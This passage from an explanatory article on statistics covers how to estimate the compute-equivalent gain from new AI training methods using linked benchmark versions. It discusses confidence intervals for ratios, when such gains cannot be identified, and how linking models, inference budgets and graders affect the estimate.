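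A straight line is a poor approximation over such a wide range. *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* presents Fieller's method alongside the delta method. Fieller's method multiplies each possible value of the ratio by k and keeps the value if the result could plausibly equal G. In this example, it gives an interval of about 3-fold to 460-fold.

Fieller's range can also have no upper end. *Ratios* (2007) explains that this happens when the data can't distinguish the denominator from zero. It cites a theorem that any method which always produces finite limits can be badly overconfident in such cases. With about 35 questions instead of 1,000, k's margin would reach 0.5. The data would then be consistent with extra compute having no effect, in which case no amount of it would let the old method catch up. Health economists have the same difficulty estimating the cost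 of each extra year of life when two treatments work about equally well. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* attributes the unbounded ranges to the "intrinsic nonidentifiability of the ratio."

This affects at least one published estimate. In their study of 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues treated each model family's k as exact when they gave a range of 1-fold to 50-fold for the yearly saving in compute. If the three families are a random sample, the average k has a 95% margin of about 0.10. With their other figures unchanged, the yearly saving could then be anything from about 2-fold to more than 1,000-fold. The upper figure is hard to believe, but three slopes are too few to exclude it.

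### When no answer exists

More data of the same kind would narrow all these ranges. In two situations it would not help at all.

The first case is when no system has taken both versions, as would happen in the example without models P, Q and R. Then, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index, we could add any number δ to the ability of every model that took version 2 and to the difficulty of every question in it without changing any predicted score. But the link would become 1.2 + δ, and the gain would become 24 × 10^(2δ). The scores would therefore fit equally well with methods that have not improved (δ = −0.69) and methods that are 2,400 times as efficient (δ = 1), however many questions the models answer.

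A single model that took both versions removes this freedom, because its ability cannot be higher by δ on one version and unchanged on the other. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves the general rule. Test-takers and questions can be drawn as dots, with a line from each test-taker to each question they answered. The data can determine all the abilities and difficulties if and only if the lines connect every dot to every other, directly or through other dots. The paper uses such connections to compare people who had sat different forms of a college admission test, and to compare the voting of US senators who had never served together, through the votes of others whose terms overlapped.

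Similar reasoning applies to rating lists, because the simplest item response model is a special case of the Bradley-Terry model, as *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) notes. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) restates a condition for Bradley-Terry ratings that Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other.

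Ford's condition requires more than a connection. Rebel 6's 1,000 straight losses connected it to Stockfish 14 but gave it no finite rating, because a larger gap always fits such a result slightly better. Similarly, if a model scores 100% on version 1 of a benchmark and 90% on version 2, the scores show that version 2 is harder but give no finite estimate of how much harder.

Separation is also impossible when compute never varies within a method. Suppose the developer had used the old method only at 10²⁴ operations and the new one only at 10²⁶. In the earlier regression for capability, C = k × log₁₀(F) + b, replacing k with any other number k′ and each model's b with b + (k − k′) × log₁₀(F) leaves every capability unchanged, so the scores cannot determine the slope. In the example, methods contribute 1.69 − 2k. If k is 0.845 they contribute nothing, and if k is 0.25 the gain is about 57,000-fold.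 Adding more models helps only if at least one method then appears at two levels of compute.

Even then, the estimate is valid only if the slope holds outside the measured range. The two smaller models and the old one cover 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, but the 24-fold gain depends on how the old method would perform with 2.4 × 10²⁷, more than 1,000 times its largest run. The new method may also have a different slope. If its k is 0.6, it could have matched the old model's 50% with about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, a gain of only 6.6-fold. Both figures would then be correct, the 24-fold gain at the new level of performance and the 6.6-fold gain at the old, as in Christiano's two chess matches.

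### Weak links

A connection between two versions makes an estimate possible, but not necessarily a precise one. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) treats a set of comparisons as an electrical circuit, with a resistor for each pair of items compared. Resistance adds up along a chain and falls when there are parallel routes. With many comparisons per pair, the error in the estimates grows as the square root of the resistance. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) extends the idea to very uneven networks. Its bound on the error in the estimated difference between two items has one term that depends on the resistance between them and another that depends on how well connected the whole network is.

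In a long series, the error depends heavily on how the items are linked. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, it grows with the square root of the number of items when each is compared only with the next, but hardly grows when all are compared with one central item. Suppose a benchmark goes through five versions, each linked only to the next with an independent error of 0.3. The error between the first and last is 0.6, which multiplies or divides the gain by 16 if k is 0.5. If the same reference models take all five versions, the first and last are linked directly, and the error is 0.3, a factor of 4.

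Keeping reference models available is difficult. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 models that LMArena had almost stopped showing to voters without announcing it. The paper also simulated 2,000 votes among seven models of known strength. When every pair could be compared, the ratings put the models in the right order. When only certain pairs could be compared, they put four of the seven in the wrong places. The simulation does not prove that LMArena's real network of comparisons has split into disconnected groups.

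Closely related models make poor links for a different reason. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For models that shared only a developer, the figure was 1.12. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so the vote depends on those details. Matches between versions of Stockfish exaggerate the gaps between them in a similar way. A link between old and new models should therefore include systems from several developers.

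The linking models should also differ in strength. The example assumes that one unit of log-odds represents the same difference in ability on both versions. If the questions in version 2 vary more in difficulty, its log-odds will rise more slowly with ability. With a slope of 0.8 instead of 1, the same scores would give a gain of about 60. With 1.25 they would give about 11. One linking model isn't enough to estimate the slope, and three as inconsistent as P, Q and R can't give a good estimate. It is safest to use linking models that score close to the new model on version 2, as R does, because the slope then matters little.

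### A changed inference budget

So far the example has assumed that every model had the same inference compute for each question. Suppose instead that the new model wrote ten times as many tokens per answer as the old one, at the same cost per token. The equation then needs another term:

C = k × log₁₀(F) + j × log₁₀(I) + b

Here I is the inference compute per question and j is how much a tenfold increase in it adds. The improvement of 1.69 is now 1.0 from training compute, j from inference compute and the rest from methods. The two original scores don't determine j. If j is 0, the gain is still 24-fold. If j is 0.3, methods contribute 0.39 and the gain falls to 6-fold. If j is 0.69, methods contribute nothing.

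Rerunning the new model with the old budget would settle the matter without an estimate of j. If the developer has withdrawn the model, a tester can use a bridge sample of similar models instead.

Whether to subtract the benefit of the new model's extra tokens depends on the budgets the linking models had. If P, Q and R had the small budget on both versions, the 1.69 includes that benefit, and the analyst should subtract it. If they had the small budget on version 1 and the large one on version 2, because the harness changed along with the questions, the link has already removed the benefit, provided the new model gains as much from extra tokens as the linking models do. With j at 0.3, for example, a measured link of 1.2 would mean that the questions were 1.5 harder and the extra tokens had offset 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 again would wrongly cut the gain from 24-fold to 6-fold.

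### Checks for a published split

A reader can make the following checks on any published division between methods and compute. The last column gives the consequences for the example.

| Check | What to look for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Several systems run on both versions, with scores well away from 0% and 100% | With no overlap, any gain fits the scores |
| Budget | The same tokens, attempts and tools for both models, or a measured correction | A larger budget worth 0.3 log-odds cuts the gain to 6 |
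| Grader | One grader for all answers, or known error rates | If version 2's grader rejects 10% of right answers, correcting every version 2 score raises the gain to about 39 |
| Compute source | The developer's own figure or an outside estimate, and which training runs it includes | An error of a factor of 2 gives 12 or 48 |
| Units | Whether k is per doubling or per tenfold increase, and whether the result is a factor, a share or a yearly rate | A k of 0.5 per tenfold increase is 0.15 per doubling, and the same result is "24-fold" or "41%" |
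| Range of scale | The largest run that used the old method | The largest run used 10²⁴ operations, but the gain depends on performance at 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Uncertainty | A range that includes errors in the link and the slope as well as the scores | About 3-fold to 460-fold |
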